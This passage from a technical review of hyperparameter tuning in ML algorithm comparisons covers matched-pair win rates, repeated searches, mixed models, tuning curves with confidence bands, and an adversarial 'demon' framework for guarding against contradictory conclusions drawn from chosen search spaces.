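The figure of 29 is somewhat too low for this rule. The Mann–Whitney test compares every run of A with every run of B, whereas the rule uses only the N matched pairs and ignores the size of each win. If A's true probability of winning a pair is 0.75, a binomial calculation gives it only an 80% chance of winning at least 21 of 30. It takes around 50 pairs to cut the chance of missing such an advantage to about 5%.

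### How often the rule is wrong

Bouthillier and colleagues tested the rule on simulated scores, using the means and variances from their five tasks. They varied A's true probability of beating B from 0.4 to 1 and compared three ways of reaching a conclusion. A false positive means declaring A better when this probability is 0.5 or less, and a false negative means missing a meaningful advantage.

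| Method | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each algorithm | About 10% | About 75% |
| Difference between averages of 50 runs | Below 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 pairs | About 5% | About 30% |

The poor result for averages is largely due to the threshold. The simulation counted A as better only if its average lead exceeded about two standard deviations of a single run, which matches the typical improvement in published papers. But with unpaired runs of equal variance, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of only about one standard deviation, so this threshold misses most advantages of that size. A t-test on the same 50 runs would miss far fewer because it sets its threshold from the measured variance. The table is good evidence against judging improvements by a fixed margin, but not against comparing averages.

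The rule reached the rates in the last row even with the lower-compute procedure. With the full procedure, its results came closer to those of an ideal method given the true variances. Bouthillier and colleagues still say they "cannot guarantee a nominal control" with the lower-compute procedure, meaning that the false-positive rate may not stay at the intended 5%.

The model with u and s suggests that this caveat matters. Suppose unlimited runs after one search are worth ten independent runs on some task, which is well inside the measured range. With 50 runs per algorithm, a nominal 5% test on the averages would find a difference between equally good algorithms about 44% of the time, and half of those differences would favor A. The simulated rates look better partly because their no-advantage cases include some in which A is actually worse, which are easier to get right.

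### Who uses which procedure

Tuning only once has become the practical default. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), who present *deep-significance*, a software package for significance tests, write that the scores should ideally come from different hyperparameters as well as different seeds. Because that often takes too much computation, they follow Bouthillier and colleagues and assume that the user searches for hyperparameters once, fixes them and varies everything else.

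The full procedure is feasible for small models. Fregonara and colleagues used it in their study of tuning on test data, with 30 repetitions to satisfy the sample-size formula. Their 36,000 models took about 8,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, comparing two networks on one benchmark, with 30 repetitions and 30 settings per search, would take 1,800 models and about 400 GPU-hours. The same design is infeasible for a language model whose single training run takes thousands of GPU-hours.

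### A few searches, several runs after each

An experimenter can also do something in between by running m independent searches and then training r times at the setting each search finds. The average of the results has variance u²/m + s²/(mr), and the procedure requires m(T + r) training runs. The table uses T = 50 and u = s, with new seeds and a new split for every run.

| Searches | Runs after each search | Training runs per algorithm | Standard error |
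|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 80 | 1.02s |
| 5 | 6 | 280 | 0.48s |
| 10 | 3 | 530 | 0.37s |
| 30 | 1 | 1,530 | 0.26s |

Five searches cost less than a fifth as much as 30 and cut the standard error of the single-search design by more than half. The full procedure isn't even the most efficient way to spend its own budget. For a fixed number of training runs, the variance is lowest when

r = (s/u)·√T,

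which is about seven here. With 27 searches and seven runs after each, the total is 1,539 training runs and the standard error falls to 0.21s. Once someone has paid for a search of 50 settings, a few more runs at the winner cost little.

The analysis has to account for this grouping. The safe method is to average the runs after each search and apply a t-test to the averages, so five searches per algorithm give five data points each. Treating the 30 runs as independent would bring back much of the original problem. With u = s, the false-positive rate would be about 30% instead of 5%. With only five data points per algorithm, though, A's lead would have to exceed about 1.6s to be significant.

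### Mixed models

A mixed model does the same job more flexibly. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, explains the distinction behind it. Fixed factors have particular values that interest the experimenter, such as the two algorithms. Random factors have values drawn from many possible ones, such as seeds, and the experimenter wants conclusions that hold for new draws. To treat tuning as a random factor, one can write the score of run r after search i of algorithm a as

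score = M_a + h_ai + e_air.

The terms mean the same as in the section on seeds, but each algorithm now has several searches. Fitting the model therefore gives estimates of u and s along with M_A − M_B and its standard error. If u is large, further compute should go to more searches, and if it is small, to more runs after each search. When both algorithms share data splits, the model can include another random term for the split.

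Recent work uses such models, but mostly for other sources of variation. Williams treats initial weights and training sets as random and assumes the hyperparameters are already optimized. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares a network with memory to one without, training each from the same 30 seeds. Its random terms cover the seed, the test map, their interaction, and evaluation noise. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024) uses mixed models to compare tuning methods, with the benchmark as the random factor, and *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) uses the approach to test its own results.

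Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, come closer to including tuning in the test. They reexamined R3F, a method for fine-tuning the language model BART to summarize news articles. R3F adds a penalty when small random changes to the model's input change its output, and the hyperparameter λ sets the penalty's strength. They trained R3F at all 30 combinations of three λ values, two kinds of noise and five seeds, and ordinary BART with 18 seeds. They scored the summaries by their overlap with reference summaries (higher is better).

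| Comparison | BART | BART with R3F | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of each | 40.81 | 41.40 | < 0.0001 |
| All settings pooled | 40.84 | 36.40 | < 0.0001 |

Which algorithm is significantly better changes when the analysis includes all the settings. λ accounted for 28% of the variance in R3F's scores, while the seed accounted for 0.2%. This conflicts with the R3F developers' aim of making fine-tuning less sensitive to such choices.

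The second row does not show that R3F loses after tuning. Pooling gives every λ equal weight, including the highest value, 0.1, at which R3F did worse. A search on validation data would probably have rejected that value. The comparison measures how R3F does at a random point on its published grid, while BART has no λ and so no bad values of it to lower its average. The p-value also does not fully account for uncertainty about λ, because the test has a random term for each article but none for the setting. Thousands of articles can therefore produce a tiny p-value even though the experiment contains only three values of λ.

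Boquet and colleagues did give each hyperparameter setting its own random term, but they also drew settings at random instead of running searches. In both studies, the average depends heavily on how many bad settings are in the pool. Ulmer and colleagues repeat an example in which thousands of runs of a word-tagging model, with many settings and seeds, had a mean accuracy of 92.2% with Adam and 91.9% with RMSProp. The median, however, was higher with RMSProp, at 93.5% compared with 93.2% for Adam. To support a claim about tuned performance, an analysis has to give each search its own random term and use only scores from settings that a search selected.

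### A precise answer for one search space

Repeating the search does not average over the choice of search space. If the space favors A, the interval is valid for a comparison biased toward A.

The biased result can look convincing in the invented example with five learning rates. Suppose the grid leaves out the middle rate, and the experimenter repeats the whole grid search 30 times. The selected settings average 80 points for A and 81 for B. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points per run, B wins about 92% of pairs, or roughly 28 of 30. The interval for B's win rate runs from 0.83 to 1, so B counts as significantly and meaningfully better. If the grid includes the middle rate, A leads by 2 points and wins nearly every pair. Both experiments follow the full procedure correctly, and more repetitions would only strengthen their opposite conclusions.

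Real searches often leave some hyperparameters fixed. When Bouthillier and colleagues tuned an image classifier, they searched over the learning rate, its schedule, momentum and weight decay, but fixed the batch size at 128 to make it easier to train several models on one GPU. This was harmless for measuring variance, but if they had been comparing two algorithms and one needed a larger batch, every repeated search would have put that algorithm at the same disadvantage.

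## Comparing performance at every tuning budget

Repeating a search 30 times gives a precise comparison at one tuning budget. If each search tried 50 settings, the result doesn't show which algorithm would be ahead after 5 settings or after 500. A tuning curve covers the whole range by plotting the best score a search has reached against the number of settings tried, so it can support a claim that one algorithm is better after a given budget. With random search, one pool of trials is enough to estimate the curve, where a trial is one setting, trained and scored. This works because any k of those trials are themselves a random search with a budget of k.

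### The best of k trials

Let F(y) be the probability that a single trial scores y or lower. The best of k trials scores y or lower only if all k do. Random search draws its trials independently, so the probabilities multiply, and the best of k trials has the distribution function F(y)^k. For example, if 80% of trials score 80 or lower, the probability that the best of ten trials scores 80 or lower is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

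In the invented example with five learning rates, suppose each trial draws one of the rates at random and may draw the same rate again. A scores 84 at one rate, 80 at two, 70 at one and 60 at one. Weighting each score by its probability of being the best of k gives the expected curves:

A: 84 − 4·0.8^k − 10·0.4^k − 10·0.2^k

B: 82 − 0.8^k − 2·0.4^k

The last two columns of the table assume instead that a search never tries the same rate twice.

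| Trials (k) | A | B | A, no repeats | B, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| 2 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| 3 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 81.6 |
| 4 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| 5 | 82.6 | 81.7 | 84.0 | 82.0 |

With repeats allowed, the winner changes from B to A between three and four trials. B leads at first because it does reasonably well at every rate, while A does poorly at two. A longer search is more likely to include the one rate at which A excels. Without repeats, as in the earlier table of four claims, A takes the lead one trial earlier, at k = 3.

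### Estimating the curve from one search

In a real experiment nobody knows F. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed replacing it with the share of observed trials that score y or lower. If N trials have the scores y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ y_N, the estimated best score after k trials is

Σ yᵢ · [(i/N)^k − ((i − 1)/N)^k].

This needs no training beyond the search itself. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a convolutional neural network, on a task that grades sentences from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to 10 trials, and the network had the higher expected accuracy for larger budgets. Reporting only the best scores, 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network, would have hidden logistic regression's advantage at small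 budgets. The point at which the network takes the lead also depends on how the budget is measured. One run of the network took 39 seconds on a GPU and one run of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, so all 50 trials of logistic regression take about as long as two network trials. If the budget were measured in time, the network would take the lead later.

In another of their comparisons, the best input for a sentiment classifier depended on the tuning budget. Fixed word vectors alone did best with less than two hours of tuning. Adding vectors from a pretrained language model called ELMo did best with between about six hours and a day, and adding them while also fine-tuning ELMo did best with ten days.

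Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula tends to underestimate the curve. It is equivalent to drawing k of the N observed scores with replacement, so it sometimes counts one trial twice and misses the best one. They proposed drawing without replacement, which removes the bias. If we treat the five rates in the table above as five observed trials, drawing with replacement puts B ahead at k = 3, while drawing without replacement puts A ahead using the same ten scores.

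Removing the bias makes the estimate noisier. At k = N, for example, the unbiased estimate is the best score observed. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, found in simulations that the original formula had the smallest average squared error. When they compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 trials of each, the unbiased estimate led to the wrong choice more often.

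With so few trials, though, the result depends more on which trials happen to be drawn than on which formula is used. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, reanalyzed searches by Tang and colleagues that had tuned two networks for sorting news documents, a plain network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and an LSTM, which reads text in order. They drew 25 trials of each. The LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 trials under the original formula and after 13 under the unbiased one. They then drew a different 25 trials of each, and the LSTM never caught up under either formula. Nothing in either pair of curves showed that 25 trials were too few.

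### Why the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap works badly for adding a margin of error here because no resample of the trials can contain a score higher than the best one observed. The median curve shows the score that half of all searches with budget k would reach. When k equals the number of trials, N, the best observed score is below this median half the time by definition, so any interval that stops at the best observed score misses the true value at least half the time. For smaller budgets, the chance of this kind of miss is 0.5^(N/k), which is 18% for a budget of 20 estimated from 50 trials.

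Tang and colleagues measured the problem for the average curve by simulating searches from known score distributions, which let them check each interval against the true value. With 50 trials, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by k = 20. The top end of the curve depends on the few best trials, and even a long search has few of those.

### Confidence bands from the whole distribution

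Lourie and colleagues solved this by putting the margin of error on F and converting it afterwards. Their method has three steps:

1. From the N trials, compute a lower limit L(y) and an upper limit U(y) that contain F(y) at every score y at once, with a chosen probability such as 80%.
2. Raise both limits to the power k. If L(y) ≤ F(y) ≤ U(y), then L(y)^k ≤ F(y)^k ≤ U(y)^k, for every k.
3. For each k, read off the score at which each limit reaches 0.5. U gives the lower edge of the band around the median curve, and L gives the upper edge.

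The first step works without knowing the shape of F. F(y) is the true percentile of a trial with score y, and if scores are continuous, a random trial's percentile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The percentile of the i-th lowest of N trials then follows a Beta(i, N + 1 − i) distribution for every algorithm and task. With 48 trials, the best one has a 95% chance of lying above the 94th percentile. The method uses this distribution to compute an interval for each trial's percentile, then widens the intervals until they all hold at once with the chosen probability.

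The second and third steps add no error, so an 80% band for F becomes an 80% band for the whole median curve. In 1,024 simulated searches for each of two models, the bands contained the true curve as often as they should. The guarantee is exact only for continuous scores. Accuracy on a small validation set takes few distinct values, and for such scores the researchers recommend a wider band based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They prefer the median curve to the average because a rare extreme score can move an average arbitrarily far. A band for the average therefore needs known limits on the score.

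These bands need many trials to be informative at large tuning budgets. Beyond some budget, the trials no longer limit how good the best result could be, and the band's upper edge jumps to the highest possible score. At 80% confidence, bounding the curve up to a budget of k takes about 6.25 × k trials. Comparing two algorithms therefore takes about 125 trials of each at a budget of 20, and about 310 at a budget of 50. Repeating a search of 50 settings 30 times takes far more, 1,530 runs per algorithm, but those repetitions also redraw the data. The trials behind a tuning curve normally all share one training and validation split, so the band leaves out variation from the choice of split.

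### Weak, fair and strong evidence

Lourie and colleagues tentatively suggest comparing two algorithms with a rule based on how far their bands overlap. The rule's condition must hold over a substantial part of the curve.

| Evidence that one algorithm is better | Condition |
|---|---|
| Weak | One algorithm's band excludes the other's estimated curve |
| Fair | Each band excludes the other's estimated curve |
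| Strong | The bands do not overlap |

Their main example compares the language model DeBERTaV3 with its predecessor DeBERTa at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tuned five hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and used 48 random trials per model. At 80% confidence, they found strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 is better at all budgets. By their figure of 6.25, however, 48 trials give an upper bound on the curve only for budgets up to about eight trials. For larger budgets, the support comes from repeating the analysis with all 1,024 trials they had run of each model, which left the conclusion largely unchanged.

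They used the same method to test whether tuning the number of passes was better than leaving it at the default of three. The default did slightly better, but the evidence was weak.

The rule has no stated error rate, but the bands' coverage puts an upper limit on it. If both bands contain their true curves, they must show the right order wherever they don't overlap. With independent trials, two 80% bands both contain their true curves at least 64% of the time, so a "strong" verdict could be wrong in at most 36% of experiments, or just under 10% with 95% bands. The real rate should be much lower, because the bands would have to miss by enough to separate in the wrong direction. "A substantial part of the curve" is also open to interpretation, so an experimenter should name the budgets of interest before looking at the curves.

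### Extrapolating beyond the trials run

Bounding the curve further than this requires an assumption about the shape of F near its best end. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derived one from geometry. Suppose lower scores are better, as with a loss or an error rate, so that F(y) is now the probability of a trial at least as good as y. At the best setting, the loss is at its minimum and its slope is zero. Close by, it therefore rises roughly with the square of the distance, like the bottom of a bowl. The settings with a loss below y fill an ellipsoid around the best one, and the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to (y − α)^(γ/2), where α is the lowest achievable loss and γ is the number of directions in which the loss changes. If the search samples this region evenly, the probability of landing in it follows the same formula:

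F(y) = ((y − α) / (β − α))^(γ/2).

The value β sets how concentrated the scores are near the best one. Adding normally distributed seed noise with standard deviation σ gives a four-parameter distribution that the researchers call the noisy quadratic.

The most informative parameter is γ, the effective number of hyperparameters. Apart from noise, the gap between the best of k trials and α shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−2/γ). Doubling the number of trials cuts the gap to a quarter if γ is 1, to a half if γ is 2, and to about 70% if γ is 4. The parameter α is also useful in a comparison because it is the expected loss of the best setting, whereas the best validation score in a long search can fall below α because of noise.

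To test the formula, Lourie and colleagues ran 1,024 random trials each for training a small language model, fine-tuning DeBERTaV3, and training the image classifier ResNet18. The formula fitted the best 44%, 57% and 34% of trials, so it described nearly the whole tuning curve after the first few trials. They also retrained ResNet18 128 times with each of eight hyperparameter settings. The scores were close to normally distributed for all but the worst setting, and their spread was constant among the better settings. The estimate of γ was 1 for DeBERTaV3, although they had tuned five hyperparameters, and 2 for three image classifiers, for which they had tuned seven. These estimates agree with Omi and colleagues' finding that only a few hyperparameters usually matter.

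They then repeated the analysis with a more realistic 48 trials per case. The bands that assume nothing about F became useless after 8 trials, while the bands based on the formula extended beyond 48.

The extra reach depends on several assumptions. The best setting has to lie inside the search space, because the slope may not be zero at an edge. The loss must be smooth near that setting, and the search must sample evenly there, which usually means drawing learning rates on a logarithmic scale. The noise has to be normally distributed with a constant spread. Someone also has to decide where the formula starts to apply, and the researchers did this by eye. In their three cases, the formula held in a region that would contain about 16 to 27 of 48 trials, so the fit rests on little data.

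In a follow-up, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the region can be much smaller. They compared two versions of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. One version rescales the signal before each processing step (pre-norm), and the other rescales it after (post-norm). The formula fitted pre-norm models readily but fitted only the very best trials of post-norm models. The team ran about 510 post-norm trials at each of two sizes, compared with 128 for pre-norm. An experimenter with 48 post-norm trials could easily have fitted the formula to scores it does not describe.

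The same study found that small models need more tuning than large ones. The share of random settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. At those rates, finding such a setting with 95% probability takes 37 trials for the small model and 10 for the large one. So with a tuning budget that is ample for a large model, a comparison of small models may still depend mostly on luck in tuning. The extra trials are practical because small models take far less compute to train. The team estimates that a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

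The ranking of algorithms can keep changing after their curves flatten, as Omi and colleagues found on continuous-movement tasks. On Atari games, they found that the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving.

### A curve for one search space and one way of searching

F depends on the search space and the distribution used to sample trials from it, so changing either one changes the curve. In the invented example, dropping the lowest and highest learning rates removes B's early lead. The two algorithms then tie at 81.3 with one trial, and A is ahead at every larger budget. Dropping the middle rate instead puts B ahead at every budget. As with repeated searches, running more trials would narrow the confidence bands but would not show which search space was fair.

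Narrow search ranges can also make an algorithm look easy to tune, as they may have done for DiLoCo. Dodge and colleagues note that well-known models may have better ranges because people have more experience with them, and that there is often no way to measure the effect of that experience.

The formula F(y)^k also holds only for independent trials. In Bayesian optimization, or when a person adjusts settings by hand, each choice depends on earlier scores, so those trials cannot go into the pool. Someone who knows an algorithm well may find a good setting in a few attempts, while random search needs dozens. Dodge and colleagues estimated that random search would take 55 trials, or about 18 days on one GPU, to match the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model. BiDAF's developers had not reported how they tuned it, but Dodge and colleagues suspect they combined intuition with extensive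 tuning by hand. A random-search curve for BiDAF would show how hard the model is to tune without that experience, and it could rank BiDAF below a rival that BiDAF would beat if its own developers tuned it.

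## Requiring separate searches to agree

Repeated searches and tuning curves deal with luck only within a search space that someone has already chosen. Cooper and colleagues argue that statistics is the wrong tool for dealing with that choice, because nobody draws the search space from a distribution. Nobody would know which distribution to use, so the probability that a different grid would have reversed the result is undefined.

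They ask instead whether anyone could have reversed the result. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text with two optimizers, heavy ball (another name for SGD with momentum) and a variant called Nesterov momentum. Nesterov did better when the grid of learning rates was 1, 5, 10 and so on up to 40, but heavy ball did better when the grid was 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first grid contains every rate in the second, so a reader who saw both would trust the first. But a paper normally shows only one grid, and either of these would look reasonable alone.

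### An adversary with a budget

René Descartes imagined an evil demon that devotes all its effort to deceiving him. Cooper and colleagues imagine one that tries to deceive a researcher by running hyperparameter searches. Each search produces a log of the code, seed, search choices and results. The demon can run searches with any permitted choices and any seed, and can delete any logs it dislikes. It then hands the remaining logs to the researcher, who draws conclusions from them in the usual way. The demon cannot tamper with the random number generator, so it has to wait for a lucky result.

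The demon represents the worst case, in which someone picks a misleading grid on purpose. An honest researcher can pick the same grid by accident, so a procedure that withstands the demon also protects against that mistake.

A demon with unlimited time could produce almost any result, so Cooper and colleagues limit its time. They write ◇ₜp if the demon has a strategy that is certain to make p true and takes time t or less on average. The demon can make a result certain by repeating a search until it works. If a search of ten trials has a one in twenty chance of giving the desired result, the demon needs 20 searches on average, or 200 trials. The definition therefore measures how possible a result is by the average time needed to produce it.

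Let Bp mean that the researcher concludes p, where p might be "SGD outperforms Adam". The researcher may never conclude both p and not-p from the same logs, but may conclude nothing. A procedure is deceptive if the demon could lead the researcher to p and could also lead the researcher to not-p. A non-deceptive procedure has to satisfy, for every claim p,

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p),

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The grid searches on Adam and SGD violate this condition, since a grid with Adam's default epsilon supports one conclusion and a grid with larger values supports the opposite.

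### The skeptical reasoner

Suppose an ordinary reasoner believes whatever the best scores indicate. A skeptical reasoner concludes p only if the ordinary reasoner does and the demon could not have led the ordinary reasoner to not-p. With Sp for "the skeptical reasoner concludes p" and B now standing for the ordinary reasoner,

Sp = Bp ∧ ¬◇ₜB¬p.

The demon cannot deceive this skeptic. Suppose it could lead the skeptic to p with one strategy and to not-p with another. The first strategy would have to end in a situation from which the demon can no longer lead the ordinary reasoner to not-p within its budget. But deleting logs takes no time, so the demon can always start over and do anything it could do at the beginning. If it cannot lead the ordinary reasoner to not-p at the end of the first strategy, then it could not have done so at the start. This contradicts the second strategy, which must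 lead the ordinary reasoner to not-p because the skeptic concludes not-p only when the ordinary reasoner does.

This argument works for any pair of algorithms and any search method. But the definition is hard to apply directly, because doing so requires knowing the outcome of every search the demon might run.

### Splitting one search into groups

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a practical version that uses random search. The experimenter runs K × R trials and splits them into R groups of K. The ordinary reasoner judges each group as if it were the only search, and the skeptic accepts only the conclusions that all R groups support. The split works only because random-search trials are independent, which tuning curves also require.

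Suppose each group of K trials leads the ordinary reasoner to the demon's preferred conclusion with probability Q. All R groups then lead to that conclusion with probability Q^R. Each attempt takes KR trials, so the demon needs KR/Q^R trials on average. With K = 10 and Q = 0.5, the demon needs 20 trials for one group and 102,400 for ten. A researcher whose conclusion holds in almost every search usually needs only one attempt, which takes 100 trials for ten groups.

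Requiring all groups to agree is also a form of the sign test, a familiar statistical test. If two algorithms are equally likely to win each group, all R groups agree with probability 2 × 0.5^R, which is about 3% for six groups. However, the test misses many real differences. With 17 groups, an algorithm that has a 90% chance of winning each group would win all 17 only 17% of the time. It would need a 96% chance in each group to have a 50% chance of winning all 17.

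### What the guarantee requires

The defense fails if the demon can bring Q close to 1 for both p and not-p by changing the distribution from which it samples settings. The theorem behind the method therefore limits how much the permitted distributions may differ. No set of hyperparameter settings may be more than e^γ times as probable under one as under another (γ is a bound on what mathematicians call the Rényi divergence of infinite order). Over K independent trials, this factor can grow to e^(γK). The procedure is then non-deceptive if

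R ≥ √(t·e^(γK)/K).

The budget t is defined as time, but in the proof each of the demon's attempts uses KR of it, so t here is a number of trials. For fixed K and γ, R grows only with the square root of t, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that honest researchers can defend themselves against adversaries with much larger budgets. Whether they can depends mainly on γK, which is in the exponent. The table uses t = 1,000 and K = 10.

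| γ | Largest permitted ratio (e^γ) | Groups required (R) | Total trials | Trials by a tighter calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 17 | 170 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 45 | 450 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 122 | 1,220 | 650 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1,485 | 14,850 | 1,000 |

With γ = 0.1, the honest researcher needs 170 trials to withstand a demon that can run 1,000. With γ = 1, the researcher needs 14,850, almost 15 times as many as the demon can run. The guarantee is then trivial, because the demon cannot produce a log that long. Requiring 1,001 trials without splitting them would protect against this demon equally well.

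The last column shows that the formula asks for more trials than necessary. According to the proof, the demon cannot raise Q above 1/(1 + e^(−γK)) for both conclusions, so the harder one takes at least KR(1 + e^(−γK))^R trials on average. The column gives the smallest KR for which this exceeds 1,000. Even by this calculation, γ = 1 requires as many trials as the demon's whole budget. (The published proof reaches the square-root formula by using 1/(1 + x) ≤ e^(−x), which is the wrong way round. The formula survives, because 1/(1 + x) ≤ 2^(−x) does hold for x between 0 and 1 and is enough to complete the argument.)

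Larger groups make the requirement harder to meet. With 50 trials per group, even γ = 0.1 requires 55 groups, or 2,750 trials in total. The theorem is therefore most useful for short searches, which tend to be the least consistent.

A γ of 0.1 also allows very little disagreement. Suppose one experimenter samples learning rates evenly between 0.001 and 0.1, and another samples the same range on a logarithmic scale. The second is about 21 times as likely to draw a value near 0.001, so γ is about 3.1. At that value, the theorem would require about 46 million groups of ten.

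If the ranges differ, γ is infinite. A setting that lies inside one range and outside another has some chance of appearing in the first search and none in the second, so no finite factor can bound the ratio of the two probabilities. All the permitted distributions must therefore include exactly the same settings. But the dispute over Adam was about whether to leave epsilon at 10⁻⁸ or search over much larger values, so the theorem doesn't cover the change of search space that motivated the paper. It also doesn't cover the two grids of learning rates for the language model, because it applies only to random search.

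Requiring everyone to draw half of their trials at random from one wide common range would make γ finite but not small. If an experimenter's own range covers a tenth of the common one, the ratio can reach 11, and the theorem would require about 1.6 million groups of ten.

Ulmer and colleagues summarize the result as a formal proof that random search can protect against contradictory conclusions, compared with grid search. The protection comes from the unanimity rule and the limit on the permitted distributions. An ordinary random search has neither, so switching to it from grid search is not enough.

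### The experiment with Adam and SGD

Cooper and colleagues tested a relaxed version of the method on the image-classification task from the 2017 dispute. To find a good range for Adam's epsilon, they tried powers of ten from 10⁻¹² to 10¹², with one run at each, and narrowed the range toward the best results until it spanned 10¹⁰ to 10¹². They scaled Adam's learning rate with epsilon, keeping the ratio of the two between 0.5 and 0.7. They then ran 200 random trials each of SGD, heavy ball and Adam.

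They used majority votes instead of requiring unanimity. They drew 11 trial logs at random, applied the ordinary reasoner to each one, and recorded the majority conclusion. They repeated this 10,000 times and accepted a conclusion if its share of the majority results reached a chosen threshold.

| Conclusion | Share of verdicts | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
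| SGD does not beat Adam | 0.788 | Accepted | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Heavy ball does not beat Adam | 0.832 | Accepted | Accepted | No conclusion |

The vote contradicts the 2017 claim for both optimizers at the most lenient threshold but supports no conclusion at the strictest. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to the optimizers' similar performance, which makes a more skeptical reasoner more likely to draw no conclusion.

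The theorem doesn't cover this version, because a majority vote over overlapping samples is much weaker than unanimity among separate groups. The shares also depend on how many logs are used in each vote, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities that a conclusion is correct. If 60% of individual comparisons favored one side, a majority of 11 independent comparisons would favor it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 would do so 98% of the time. A researcher could therefore meet the strictest threshold by including more logs in each vote, without training another model. Researchers need to fix both the threshold and the size of the vote in advance.

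A larger problem is that each log contained a single trial, so the vote compared optimizers at random settings rather than after tuning. This tests the meaning of "better", among the four, in which one optimizer beats another at most reasonable settings. Roughly a third of the heavy-ball trials ended at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. A search would have discarded those settings, but in the vote they counted against heavy ball.

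The best of the 200 trials put the optimizers in the opposite order, with heavy ball at 92.44%, SGD at 92.33% and Adam at 92.14%. The vote and the usual comparison of best settings can therefore disagree on the same data. These figures don't show that heavy ball is better after tuning, because the differences are small and each figure is the highest of many single runs.

The search ranges also differed in width. Heavy ball's learning rates ran from nearly zero to 0.99, with momentum between about 0.5 and 0.99, and many of the high values made training fail. Adam had a narrow range for the ratio of learning rate to epsilon, and a separate exploratory search had picked its epsilon range. So some of Adam's support in the vote probably reflects its search space.

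Under the original rule, we can't conclude that either SGD or Adam is better, which seems right given how close they are. If the 200 published trials of each optimizer are split, in order, into 20 groups of ten, SGD has the higher best accuracy in more than half of the groups and Adam in at least six.

### Would a declared distribution be good enough?

A statistician could reply that probabilities often rest on conventions. If a field agreed on a distribution over search choices, researchers could sample from it and report how often A beats B. Bouthillier and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they randomly shifted their grids. The result would depend on the agreed distribution, just as other results depend on a conventional test set.

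Such a convention can give a probability that A wins, but the probability depends on the convention. In the invented example with five learning rates, there are 31 possible grids made from one or more of the rates. If both algorithms use the same grid, A wins with the 16 grids that include the middle rate and B wins with the other 15. A convention that weights all 31 equally gives A a 52% chance of winning. One that requires at least three rates leaves 16 grids, of which A wins 11, or 69%. Both percentages are correct under their own conventions, and the algorithms are the same in both cases.

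The adversary approach requires less agreement, because people have to agree on which search choices are permissible but not on how probable each one is. It still needs a convention, since the theorem applies only after someone has decided which distributions to permit. It also allows a single permitted grid to block any conclusion. In the example, the skeptic draws no conclusion if even one grid without the middle rate is permitted, whereas a declared distribution still gives a graded answer.

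A declared distribution works better where experimenters broadly agree, for instance on how to sample within an accepted range. Where they disagree about whether to tune a hyperparameter at all, averaging over both options gives a number that neither side has reason to accept. Checking whether the conclusion holds under each option is more informative.

Some rules for what to permit already exist. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) advises that a search space should contain the default values and be broad enough to include the best ones. For Adam, the range for epsilon should therefore cover both 10⁻⁸ and the much larger values. Cooper and colleagues recommend extending each range until performance starts to get worse.

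These rules limit the demon's options but don't remove them. Nobody knows beforehand which range contains the best values, and even a wide enough range can have too coarse a grid. In the invented example, A scores 70, 80, 80 and 60 on the grid without the middle rate. These scores fall toward both ends, as recommended, but the grid omits the only rate at which A beats B.

### Consistent conclusions can be wrong

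A researcher can satisfy the non-deception condition by never concluding anything, or by always concluding that A is better, whatever the logs contain. In either case, the demon cannot lead the researcher to contradictory conclusions. Cooper and colleagues state that their defense does not guarantee anything about the algorithms' actual performance, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) repeats the point. The defense guarantees only that an adversary with a limited budget cannot obtain contradictory conclusions.

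If all the permitted searches share a bias, it will therefore go undetected, however many groups agree. In the invented example, if every group of ten trials per algorithm left out the middle rate, nearly every group would favor B.

Consistency is still worth checking, because a procedure that could have supported either conclusion provides little evidence for the one it produced. But the trials have to cover choices that could plausibly reverse the result. Omi and colleagues note that 200 trials for every pair of algorithm and dataset is more than many evaluations can run, and even the easiest row of the theorem's table requires 170. A researcher with that many trials would learn more by dividing them between two or three search spaces that differ in a disputed choice than by splitting one space into 17 groups. One space could follow the published recommendations for A, and another could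 be the one a supporter of B would choose.

No theorem guarantees the result of this design, and a third search space might still reverse it. But the design does test the kind of change that overturned the conclusion about Adam. If the searches disagree, the researcher can narrow the claim until it holds in all of them, for example by limiting "SGD outperforms Adam" to Adam's default epsilon and the learning rate schedule tested.

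## Mapping the result over all reasonable settings (multiverse and specification-curve analysis)

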